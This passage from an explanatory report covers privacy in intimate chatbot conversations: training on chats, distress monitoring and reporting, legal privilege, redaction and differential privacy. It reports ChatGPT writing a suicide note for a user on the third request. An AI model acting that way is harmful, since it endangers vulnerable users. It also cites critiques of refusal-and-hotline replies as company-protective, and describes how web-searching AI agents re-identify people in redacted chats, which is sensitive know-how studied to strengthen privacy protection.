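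Ring and the other companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's legal theories were right. The theories also depend on a gap between what a company told users and what it did. The FTC would have a weaker case against a chatbot company whose terms say that it trains on chats and lets people review them, even if few users read the terms. The FTC warned in 2024 that a company could break the law by quietly changing its terms to let it use data for AI. In September 2025, the FTC used its power to gather information to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how their chatbots work as companions and what the companies do with personal information from conversations. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

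Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects information about a person's health no matter who holds it. A company needs consent to collect it for anything beyond what the person asked for, and individuals can sue. Training on Joanne's message would be hard to describe as part of answering it, so this law may fit her case better than any federal law.

### How far the decisions reach private chats

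The decisions concern quite different kinds of data, and few of them ruled on whether a company may train on private conversations.

| Case | Data | What it decided about training |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI, 2024 | Personal data used to train ChatGPT | No adequate legal ground; annulled in 2026 for lack of jurisdiction |
| Italy and Luka (Replika), 2025 | Conversations and other data from companion-chatbot users | Nothing final; separate inquiry opened |
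| Ireland and X, 2024 | Public posts | No ruling, because X agreed to stop |
| Cologne court and Meta, 2025 | Public posts | Allowed, in a provisional ruling |
| South Korea and Scatter Lab, 2021 and 2025 | Private messages from an advice app | Unlawful without clear consent; damages under appeal |
| FTC and Ring, 2023 | Private home videos | Settled; Ring had to delete models |

The Italian regulator's finding against OpenAI was annulled and has no legal force. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* describes it as concerning users' personal data, but it covered the period around ChatGPT's launch, when the model had learned mostly from web text rather than users' conversations.

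South Korea is the only country in the table where both a regulator and a court have ruled on training with intimate private messages. Both ruled against the company, Scatter Lab. It had been careless with names and vague about consent, though, so a company that filtered its data and explained its practices clearly might do better. The European cases mostly concern public posts, partly because the people who complained could see that companies were collecting them. It's much harder to complain about the use of private chats, which nobody else can see. Regulators have changed companies' behaviour without final decisions, as with ChatGPT's opt-out and Meta's safeguards, but other companies can't learn from those negotiations what the law requires.

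### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other laws. It would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that pseudonymised data would not count as personal for an organisation unable to identify the person.

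EU governments disagreed with much of this. In April 2026 their joint draft rejected the AI article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their negotiating position of 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), restores the article and keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this is law yet. The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which it has to negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

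noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group that has brought many GDPR complaints, calls the text "digital expropriation". noyb argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including old chats and data about people who never used an AI product. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it less drastically. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's, because that weighing is part of the legitimate-interests ground, and people would be able to object whichever legal ground a company used. noyb replies that these rights exist already, so the text adds no real protection. Both can be right, since a company would still have to do the weighing but would start from a law that names AI as an acceptable reason.

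noyb says the text passed with Germany's support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

For intimate chats, the most important part is a new exception for special-category data. According to Cornelißen, such data could be in a training set only if it was collected incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. In February 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for a clearer limit on this exception, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

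It's hard to say whether the health information in ordinary chats would count as incidental. No company sets out to collect Joanne's prescription, but health information is so common in chats that a company training on them knows it will get a great deal of it. The duty to delete also covers only information the company finds, so unless regulators required companies to search, the rule would favour those with the worst filters.

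A company that did search properly would find health information, because classifiers that look for signs of suicide risk are designed to detect it. If OpenAI collected Joanne's message because its software had flagged it, and used it to teach a later model how to answer distressed people, the health information would be the only reason for choosing the message. The exception as Cornelißen describes it would not cover this use, so the company would probably need her explicit consent. If it instead trained on her message as part of a random batch, it would have less reason to consider what the message contained.

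## Whether monitoring for distress breaks confidentiality

Suppose Joanne had told a therapist instead of a chatbot that some nights she thinks her family would be better off without her. The therapist would have a duty of confidentiality not to disclose what she said. A chatbot company scans the same sentence for danger, may show it to a reviewer, and may write to someone she knows. Critics of monitoring say that users confide in chatbots because nobody else will find out. Defenders answer that therapists also break confidentiality when a life is at stake, though therapists do so under narrower rules than that answer suggests.

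### What therapists may disclose

A therapist who heard Joanne's sentence would normally ask whether she had thought about killing herself, and whether she had a plan and the means. If she said no, they would probably agree on what she should do if the thoughts got worse, and nobody else would learn of it. If she described a plan for that night, HIPAA would let the therapist tell someone who could help, such as Darren or an ambulance crew. The therapist would have to believe in good faith that the threat was serious and imminent, and could share only what was necessary.

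HIPAA permits that disclosure but doesn't require it. However, every US state requires therapists to report suspected child abuse. States also allow involuntary commitment, which means detaining people in a hospital against their will. In California, someone who is a danger to themselves or others because of a mental disorder can be held for up to 72 hours for assessment.

The best-known duty comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist in 1969 that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. Campus police briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her that October. In 1974 the court held that therapists had a duty to warn the intended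 victim. It reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care to protect the victim, which might mean warning her, calling the police or taking other steps. The majority wrote that the privilege protecting what patients tell their therapists ends where danger to the public begins.

Joanne threatens nobody else, and in 1978 a California appeal court declined to extend Tarasoff to suicide. In that case, *Bellah v. Greenspan*, parents had sued a psychiatrist for not telling them that their daughter might kill herself. The court feared that a duty to tell families would damage treatment and do little to prevent suicides. A therapist must still treat a suicidal patient with proper care, which can include hospitalization. OpenAI roughly follows the distinction the courts drew for therapists when it reports threats against others to the police but handles suicidal adults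 through ChatGPT's replies and contacts those adults have chosen.

The comparison with therapists is too favourable to the companies in other ways. A therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can lose a licence for getting it wrong, whereas a safety reviewer reads a stranger's text and can't ask her anything.

### Crisis lines disagree about calling for help

ChatGPT gives Americans the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The lifeline's counsellors try to agree a safety plan with the caller, but they may send emergency services without consent if they think the caller is about to die and nothing else has worked. This is rare overall, since fewer than 2% of contacts involve emergency services at all, but it is much more common among the callers in most danger. Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied 491 calls in 2016 in which counsellors had judged the caller to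 be at imminent risk, and found that counsellors sent help without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of them.

Trans Lifeline, a US helpline run by and for transgender people, refuses to call emergency services unless the caller agrees. It reasons that a police visit can be dangerous for its callers, and that they won't contact a service that might send the police. In the UK, Samaritans generally leave the decision to callers who are able to make it.

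No trial appears to have compared these policies. Simply comparing deaths would be misleading, because people choose a helpline partly for its policy. But the disagreement matters for the chatbot's reply. OpenAI said in 2025 that it wasn't referring suicidal users to the police, while 988 sometimes sends police to callers. If ChatGPT tells Joanne to call 988, she may well not know either of these things.

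### What people hold back when they expect disclosure

Carol Ford and colleagues ran the best experiment, reported in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). They randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear one of three versions of a recorded visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in the third.

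Of the pupils who heard nothing about confidentiality, 39% said they would discuss sex, drugs or mental health with that doctor, compared with 46.5% of those promised confidentiality, either completely or with exceptions. The promises made a larger difference to whether pupils would return. Of those who heard nothing, 53% said they would, compared with 62% of those promised confidentiality with exceptions and 72% of those promised complete confidentiality.

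Explaining the exceptions to confidentiality scored ten points lower than promising absolute confidentiality, but still higher than saying nothing about it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to explain their monitoring. But the result may not apply to companies, because the pupils were imagining a visit to a doctor, and a doctor who makes exceptions still sounds more private than a company that lets software read everything.

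In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of high school students, 86% of those with a regular doctor said they would see that doctor for a physical illness, but only 57% would go about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs if they wanted to keep the matter private. The review *A Matter of Trust* reports that minors delay care or go without it when they fear a doctor will tell their parents, and that even a short conversation about confidentiality makes them more willing to talk.

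Adults also hide suicidal thoughts, even after choosing to go to therapy. In 2020 Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber published a study of 66 therapy clients who had hidden such thoughts from their therapists. About 70% gave practical consequences as a reason, mainly the fear of being sent to hospital.

It is harder to show that this silence leads to deaths. Justice William Clark, dissenting in Tarasoff, predicted that the new duty would increase violence because dangerous patients would avoid treatment or stop talking. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in 2014 by comparing homicide rates as states adopted different rules at different times. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. This fits Clark's prediction, but the increase may also reflect therapists turning away patients who looked like a legal risk. The estimate is suggestive at best, because only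 a few dozen states changed their rules, largely in years when homicide was rising and falling sharply for other reasons.

The consequences of raising an alarm also matter. A 2025 study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy relied on differences in how readily doctors commit patients. Among people whom one doctor would have committed and another would have released, commitment nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. This estimate doesn't cover patients whom every doctor would commit, but company reviewers will mostly be judging borderline cases.

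There is less research on police welfare visits, which officers make when someone reports concern for a person's safety. Officers have sometimes shot the person they came to check on. No good count exists of how many visits go well, so the risk per visit is unknown. The evidence is stronger that fear of these visits keeps people quiet. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which patients hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercion.

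### Evidence from chatbot users

No published experiment seems to have compared what chatbot users type when they are told the company might report them with what they type when they aren't told. Cheon and colleagues list this question for future research and rely on studies of government surveillance. One such study found fewer visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles, including ones about terrorism, after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013. Reading about terrorism is very different from confiding in a chatbot, so this evidence shows only that surveillance can change what people do online.

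Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) come closer in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a survey of 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for using chatbots, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry somebody. About a fifth (21.3%) were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after a husband with Alzheimer's.

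The researchers then asked everyone to rank six replies to a user who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Three replies kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a handover to a human. The score is the average rank of the first three replies minus the average rank of the other three. It runs from −3 to +3, and a positive score means a preference for resources and handover. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year scored +1.30. Those with such thoughts scored +0.54, and those with two or more signs of high risk scored +0.07.

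So the people escalation is meant to protect were the least keen on it, though their score near zero means they were about evenly divided rather than opposed. The whole sample was split on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Respondents were imagining a crisis, and someone in a real one might want something different.

In another experiment, reported in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 354 US users of chatbots for emotional support rate privacy settings, to learn what would make people more willing to confide. Being able to delete conversations or the whole account helped most, more than opting out of training or processing messages on the user's own device. Many doubted that deletion would remove everything, and they are right about flagged chats, which Anthropic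 may keep for two years. Safety monitoring therefore partly overrides the setting that most encourages people to confide.

### How much silence monitoring can afford

A small calculation shows what the two sides would have to establish. Let b be the share of people confiding in a chatbot whom its replies alone keep from serious harm. Let h be the additional share kept safe because the company tells somebody, and d the share who stop confiding because it might. Telling somebody does more good overall when (1 − d)(b + h) is greater than b, which is the same as

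h > b × d ÷ (1 − d)

In Ford and colleagues' experiment, adding exceptions to a promise of confidentiality cut the share willing to return from 72% to 62%, a relative fall of about 14%. If alerts deterred the same share of people from confiding in a chatbot (d = 0.14), and its replies protect 5 in 100 of those who do confide, alerts would need to protect only about 0.8 more in 100 to offset that loss.

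But h may be smaller than people assume, and h could be negative if alerts led to commitments like the borderline ones in Allegheny County. The people who fall silent may also be those at highest risk, as Varadarajan and colleagues' results hint. The formula also ignores the harm to people the company reports by mistake.

The value of b is just as uncertain. If confiding in a chatbot stops people from telling anyone who could help, b is negative, and scaring them away from the chatbot might do them good. The mother of a woman who died has made a similar argument.

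### The case for telling someone

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. She was living with her parents, who had found her a therapist and were taking her to doctors. According to MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Sophie had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. ChatGPT had urged her to get professional help and given her the 988 number. It twice refused to write her suicide note, then wrote one the third time.

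Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have let more slip to the people around her and might be alive. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have explored why Sophie wouldn't tell her therapist. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, wants companies to bring a trained person into the conversation.

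Reiley herself raised the main difficulty. In a *New York Times* essay in August 2025, she pointed out that a human therapist could have had Sophie committed, and suggested that Sophie may have hidden her darkest thoughts from her therapist because she feared this. If so, she might also have hidden them from a chatbot that could have her committed. That doesn't conclusively answer Reiley, because Sophie might then have told her friend instead. Wilcox's idea partly avoids the problem, because a counsellor who joins the chat openly lets the user answer, refuse or leave, and contacts nobody without the user's knowledge.

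The case is stronger for children. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

If the allegation is right, OpenAI had already intruded on Adam's privacy by scanning his messages, with little benefit to him. Parents also have duties towards a 16-year-old that nobody has towards an adult. Yet the evidence that people stay silent is strongest for teenagers, who most fear their parents finding out. An alert that gives parents only the reason for concern keeps some of what the teenager wanted private, but it still reveals the fact they probably most wanted to hide.

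When a user threatens other people, the victims' families have a claim of their own. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter before the attack without telling the police. After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called it unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report such concerns. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, notes that banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals have duties to report dangerous patients, while AI companies set their own threshold for reporting.

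### The case for narrow limits

Cheon and colleagues start from the opposite presumption, that a company should use a conversation only to answer it and must justify any other use. They derive conditions for going to the police from US rules on therapists, health records and stored messages. A human should find a serious danger to life or physical safety, based on facts in the conversation. The danger should normally be imminent and the target identifiable. The company should hand over no more than it needs to and publish its criteria beforehand. They also recommend never referring suicidal users to the police, since suicide is not a crime in most countries.

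The study then reviewed 27 public documents from six US companies. Only OpenAI limited referral to cases of danger to life or safety, and only OpenAI ruled out reporting self-harm to the police. Even that depends on reading its safety posts as overriding its privacy policy, which allows much broader sharing with governments. None of the six promised to tell users after referring them. The documents show what the companies have left themselves free to do, but not how they behave in practice.

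A case from September 2026 shows why this group worries. A Florida woman wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's systems detected the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities. Police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. According to Cybernews, she said she used Claude as a diary. Anthropic may have prevented a shooting, but if she was venting, she faces prosecution over words she sent to no other person. Cheon and colleagues point out that some threat laws apply only if another person received the threat or could see it. They propose that a judge should decide separately whether prosecutors may use a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself.

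Other users fear the law rather than the company's judgment. Some women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that the chatbot might flag their questions about abortion or that the government might subpoena them. A government could ask a company that has a system for detecting suicidal users to use it to look for something else.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that Cheon and colleagues' conditions would have failed in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI said it had found no credible and imminent plan. Cheon and colleagues accept the problem and allow an exception where a conversation shows concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, even without a date or a target. The exception is reasonable, but it restores some of the discretion they wanted to remove. Their argument is much stronger for suicide, where nobody else's safety is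 at stake and the person's willingness to keep talking may be the best protection available.

### Agreeing beforehand

Therapists deal with this conflict by explaining the limits of confidentiality, usually in the first session. Some psychiatric patients also sign an advance directive while they are well, saying whom to call and which treatment they accept if they become ill. OpenAI's Trusted Contact also relies on consent given in advance. If Joanne asked for alerts and picked the person who receives them, an alert to that person does not break her confidence.

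Users seem to want the explanation. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study ranked openness about the limits of privacy second in importance among seven qualities of a chatbot's replies, behind honesty about uncertainty and ahead of warmth. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that most people would keep talking after hearing the explanation. A company could give it in two sentences: "Staff may read this chat if you seem about to hurt someone. We won't contact the police about suicidal thoughts." The company would then have to remove the clauses in its privacy policy that contradict the second sentence, and admit that the police can still ask for the chat.

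But Wilcox notes that a user can open another account without a trusted contact, and that a user whose chosen contact declines the invitation may feel worse. Adults without a contact have only the chatbot's reply. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that many replies, which consist of a refusal and a helpline number, are designed to protect the company. They want chatbots to do what trained teachers and clergy do, which is to ask directly about suicide, stay in the conversation, and help the person find a next step they feel able to take, even rehearsing a call to a crisis line. Several of them work or worked for Microsoft, and they also ask for legal protection for companies that follow such guidelines, so they have an interest in the outcome. But there is little evidence for the standard reply. According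 to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), about a third of users in the only study of helpline messages said they would follow them up.

Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbots had suggested professional help were no more likely to have contacted a professional. Those whose chatbots had suggested a friend or relative had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, though chatbots may have suggested this more often to people who already had someone to call. If the effect is real, Joanne's best chance of telling her sister may come from a chatbot that asks about her sister, without alerting anyone.

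### Whether there was any confidence to break

Some defenders of monitoring argue that it doesn't break confidentiality because chatbot companies never promised any. They say that these companies are not therapists and that users agreed to terms permitting scanning and disclosure.

This is right as a description of professional duty, since a company that reads Joanne's message doesn't breach the rules that bind her doctor. But in English law, people can owe a duty of confidence without having agreed to one, if any reasonable person would realise that the information was private. Published terms weaken a claim based on this duty considerably, though less if they are too broad for a reader to tell what the company will do.

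Chatbots also promise confidentiality themselves. Some participants in a study by Varadarajan and colleagues had received such a promise, and they tended to rely on the chatbot more than the others did. A company can hardly point to its terms when its chatbot tells a suicidal user that the conversation is just between the two of them.

The denial also leaves out the reason for confidentiality. Society lets doctors keep secrets because sick people would otherwise stay away or lie, and that reason depends on what patients expect, not on what anyone signed. In Ford and colleagues' study, the pupils who heard no promise of confidentiality were the least willing to talk. If people tell a chatbot about suicide because they think the conversation is private, disclosing what they said harms anyone who then decides to say nothing, just as it would in a clinic.

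Monitoring for distress doesn't always break confidentiality. A therapist who notices a worrying phrase hasn't disclosed anything, and neither has software that only makes ChatGPT ask a user a better question. The conflict begins when a person reads the message, and becomes serious when someone outside the company hears about it. Arguments about "monitoring" in general tend not to distinguish these cases.

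### Laws that require detection or reporting

US states have so far required companies to respond to the user. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, without personal details. Users harmed by a violation can sue. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct the user to help. Neither law requires companies to tell the user's family or the police.

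Kwesi and colleagues think that state laws leave general-purpose chatbots largely unregulated. California's law may reach further, since it covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, and people use ChatGPT that way. Illinois and Nevada have banned AI from providing mental health treatment. These bans stop companies from selling an AI therapist, but they don't stop a user from prompting a chatbot to act as one, as Sophie Rottenberg did.

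EU law comes closer to a duty to report. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must tell the police. How far chatbots count as hosting services is unsettled. The rule wouldn't cover Joanne in any case, because suicide isn't a crime. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

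Canada has debated going further. In May 2026, Giansante called for clear, enforceable reporting obligations and described talks between the AI minister, Evan Solomon, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, also want a regulator but warn against starting with reporting. They say it raises problems with privacy and Canada's Charter of Rights, and ignores how companies design chatbots. They would require risk assessments, published safety plans and independent enforcement.

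Owen and Hayes seem to have the better order. A company that is penalized for missing a dangerous user, but not for reporting a harmless one, will report too many. Cheon and colleagues cite a Stanford study of the American system for reporting child abuse images, where poor reports already overload the police. Those images are illegal in themselves, but a remark about despair or anger is usually legal, and somebody has to work out what it meant.

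### Whether chats should be privileged

Confidentiality is a therapist's duty not to disclose what patients say, and privilege prevents a court from forcing the therapist to testify or hand over notes. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege in federal courts for conversations with psychotherapists, including licensed social workers. It reasoned that without this protection patients would say less, so courts would gain little evidence and the public would lose the benefit of treatment. It added that the privilege would have to give way if the therapist could avert a serious threat only by disclosing what the patient said.

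Altman has asked for something similar since June 2025, when he wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. OpenAI was then fighting the order to preserve chats in the *New York Times* case, so a privilege would have served its interests. But the argument from *Jaffee* still applies, because people confide in chatbots about the same things they tell therapists. In September 2025 Altman repeated the call and listed exceptions, including threats to someone's life. He also said that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities if harm was imminent. His version of privilege would therefore include monitoring, as a therapist's does.

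Courts haven't created an AI privilege. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the defendant couldn't expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy let it share users' data with others, including the authorities. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff who was representing herself hand over her work with ChatGPT. The judge relied on a rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit, and treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person she had told. Neither case involved someone in distress, and the Michigan rule wouldn't protect Joanne's chat if it came up in a custody dispute with Darren.

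By Rakoff's reasoning, the more broadly a company reserves the right to read and report chats, the weaker its users' claim that the chats were confidential. A legislature could still create a privilege for such chats, but it would probably impose duties on the companies in return, since therapists' privilege comes with licensing, training and liability for poor care.

It would also have to decide who holds the privilege. If the privilege belongs to the user, Joanne can keep her message out of court, and after a user's death the person handling the estate can usually choose to release the chats. If the company could invoke it, OpenAI might have used it to withhold the conversations on which the Raines based their case.

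## Removing or limiting personal details in training

A company that trains on chats can try to protect the people in them before, during or after training. Before training, it can redact the text by replacing names, addresses and numbers with placeholders. During training, it can use differential privacy to limit how far any one record changes the model. After training, it can try unlearning, which means altering the model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on a particular text.

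### How Privacy Filter redacts a message

OpenAI has published its redaction model, Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and test on a laptop. OpenAI runs a version of it on Project Lily's conversations before contractors rate them.

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of detail that the model looks for: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The model gives every token in a text one of 33 labels. One label marks ordinary text, and each category has four labels that show whether the token begins, continues or ends a personal detail, or is a whole one by itself. A second step picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so that a phone number can't end before it has begun. Other software then replaces each marked passage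 with the name of its category.

By these definitions, Joanne's message should come out like this:

> I've been having panic attacks since February, mostly in the car outside work. My doctor put me on sertraline 50mg and I haven't told PRIVATE_PERSON because we're arguing about the kids and he'd use it. I'm the only music teacher at a small school so everyone would know if I went off sick. Some nights I think they'd all be better off without me. Is it normal to feel worse the first two weeks?

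The filter changed one word. It covers dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth, but "February" doesn't identify anyone. It has no category for illnesses, drugs or jobs. De Bourcy and colleagues say they trained it to focus on personal identifiers and often to leave context that isn't strongly tied to a person. They also warn against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity.

Removing "Darren" still helps, because a model can't repeat a name that the company removed from the training text. Redaction protects Joanne better against a model that repeats its training data than against a person who obtains the data.

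### How often the filter misses something

Recall is the share of personal details that the filter finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. On PII-Masking-300k, a large set of invented texts, recall was 98% and precision was 94%. On SPY, a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, recall was about 80% and precision was 41%.

The low precision is less serious than it looks because SPY counts only the personal details of the person asking the question. Removing the details of somebody like Darren counts as an error, even though a careful company would want them removed. The missed details are the bigger problem. Further training on a tenth of the SPY examples raised both measures to 96%, which suggests that a company should adapt the filter to its own users' chats. A person or another model would first have to mark the personal details in some of those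 chats.

The filter also depends heavily on clues in the surrounding text. In OpenAI's tests with short English examples, recall was 86% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the personal detail, 71% when it came just after, and 58% when there was no such phrase. Addresses were the hardest to detect, with recall of 41% even when a clue came first.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The average was 0.78 for email addresses, which look much the same everywhere, but only 0.40 for people's names. On general text in Ukrainian and Farsi, the score for names was below 0.05. The filter is meant for private messages rather than that kind of text, but users who write in those languages still have reason to worry.

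Small error rates add up across many names or chats. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested tools that hide names in criminal case files so that prosecutors can decide on charges without knowing a suspect's race. It found that Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the sampled cases. Chats are shorter than case files, but people write many of them. If the filter caught "Darren" 98% of the time and Joanne mentioned him once in each of fifty chats, the chance that his name would remain in at least one chat is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

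### Finding people in redacted text

Even a perfect filter would leave in the mentions of the music teacher, the small school and the sick leave. Identifying Joanne from these details would once have taken hours of searching, but AI models that can search the web have made it easy.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of 125 interviews, 24 mentioned published work, and a model with web search matched six of those to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li told Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a fair answer for people who agreed to publication, but chatbot users haven't, so redaction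 has to work as a safeguard for them.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them all to a model with web access. The model correctly named one person by combining a rough location, a job, a research topic and the timing of events. The researchers could confirm the answer because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen. The identifying details were spread over several conversations, none of which would have been enough by itself.

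In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, so that the correct answers would be known. The interviews left out the speakers' names, but the best models still identified 47% to 48% of the speakers. The researchers then tried several ways of protecting 143 interviews whose speakers had been identified by at least one model.

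| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average success of 12 model set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Identifying passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After ordinary masking, at least one set-up still identified 85.3% of the 143 people. Removing whole passages worked much better. Wen and Li chose the passages using a small model trained on records of how earlier attempts to identify people had succeeded, including what the models had searched for. That model would probably mark a phrase like "the only music teacher at a small school". False details worked about as well as removal, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

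These results overstate the danger to Joanne because scientists have publications and the Reddit users had websites. A search might find her on a school's staff page, but no public page shows which music teacher takes sertraline, so a stranger would have only a list of candidates.

A chatbot company can try to identify the user behind an anonymous chat without searching the web, by comparing it with other chats it holds. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could match an anonymous chat to a user whose earlier chats it already had. They converted each chat into a list of numbers representing its content and looked for the closest match. With a threshold that wrongly matched 10% of users who had no earlier chats, they correctly linked at least one chat for 50% to 75% of a small group of programmers,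 and for up to about 10% of users in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Rewriting the chats to hide names and writing style made almost no difference.

The method falsely matches one newcomer in ten, so a match suggests who wrote a chat but doesn't prove it. However, Joanne keeps returning to the same school, husband and drug, and the method relies on subject matter. If a company strips the account number from some of her chats and keeps others under her name, it could plausibly reconnect some of the stripped chats to her.

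### What differential privacy promises

Redaction depends on spotting each personal detail. Differential privacy instead limits the effect of a whole record, whatever it contains. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D is the training data with Joanne's chat, and D′ is the same data without it. The formula requires that any model the company could produce is nearly as likely with D as with D′. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which this limit fails.

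The factor e^ε caps how much examining the model can shift the odds that Joanne's chat was in the training data. It is about 2.7 when ε is 1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 2,981 when ε is 8. The table leaves out δ.

| ε | Largest shift in the odds | Someone who started at 50% could reach | Someone who started at 0.1% could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 0.73% |
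| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 75% |

These figures are upper bounds that hold even against someone who knows every other text in the training data. Real attackers know much less, so a model with an ε of 8 may be quite safe in practice. At that value, though, the formula alone guarantees little protection.

A model trained with differential privacy can still learn what many people say. If thousands of users report feeling worse in their first two weeks on sertraline, the model can learn that, and any one user's chat will have had almost no effect.

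### How training hides one message

The standard method is called DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training, in which the developer computes a gradient for each batch of text, meaning the adjustment to the parameters that would make that text more probable. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record. If its length is greater than a limit C, shrink it to C by multiplying it by C ÷ ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is its length.
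3. Add the gradients together, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the expected batch size.
4. Adjust the parameters, and add the privacy cost of this round to a running total.

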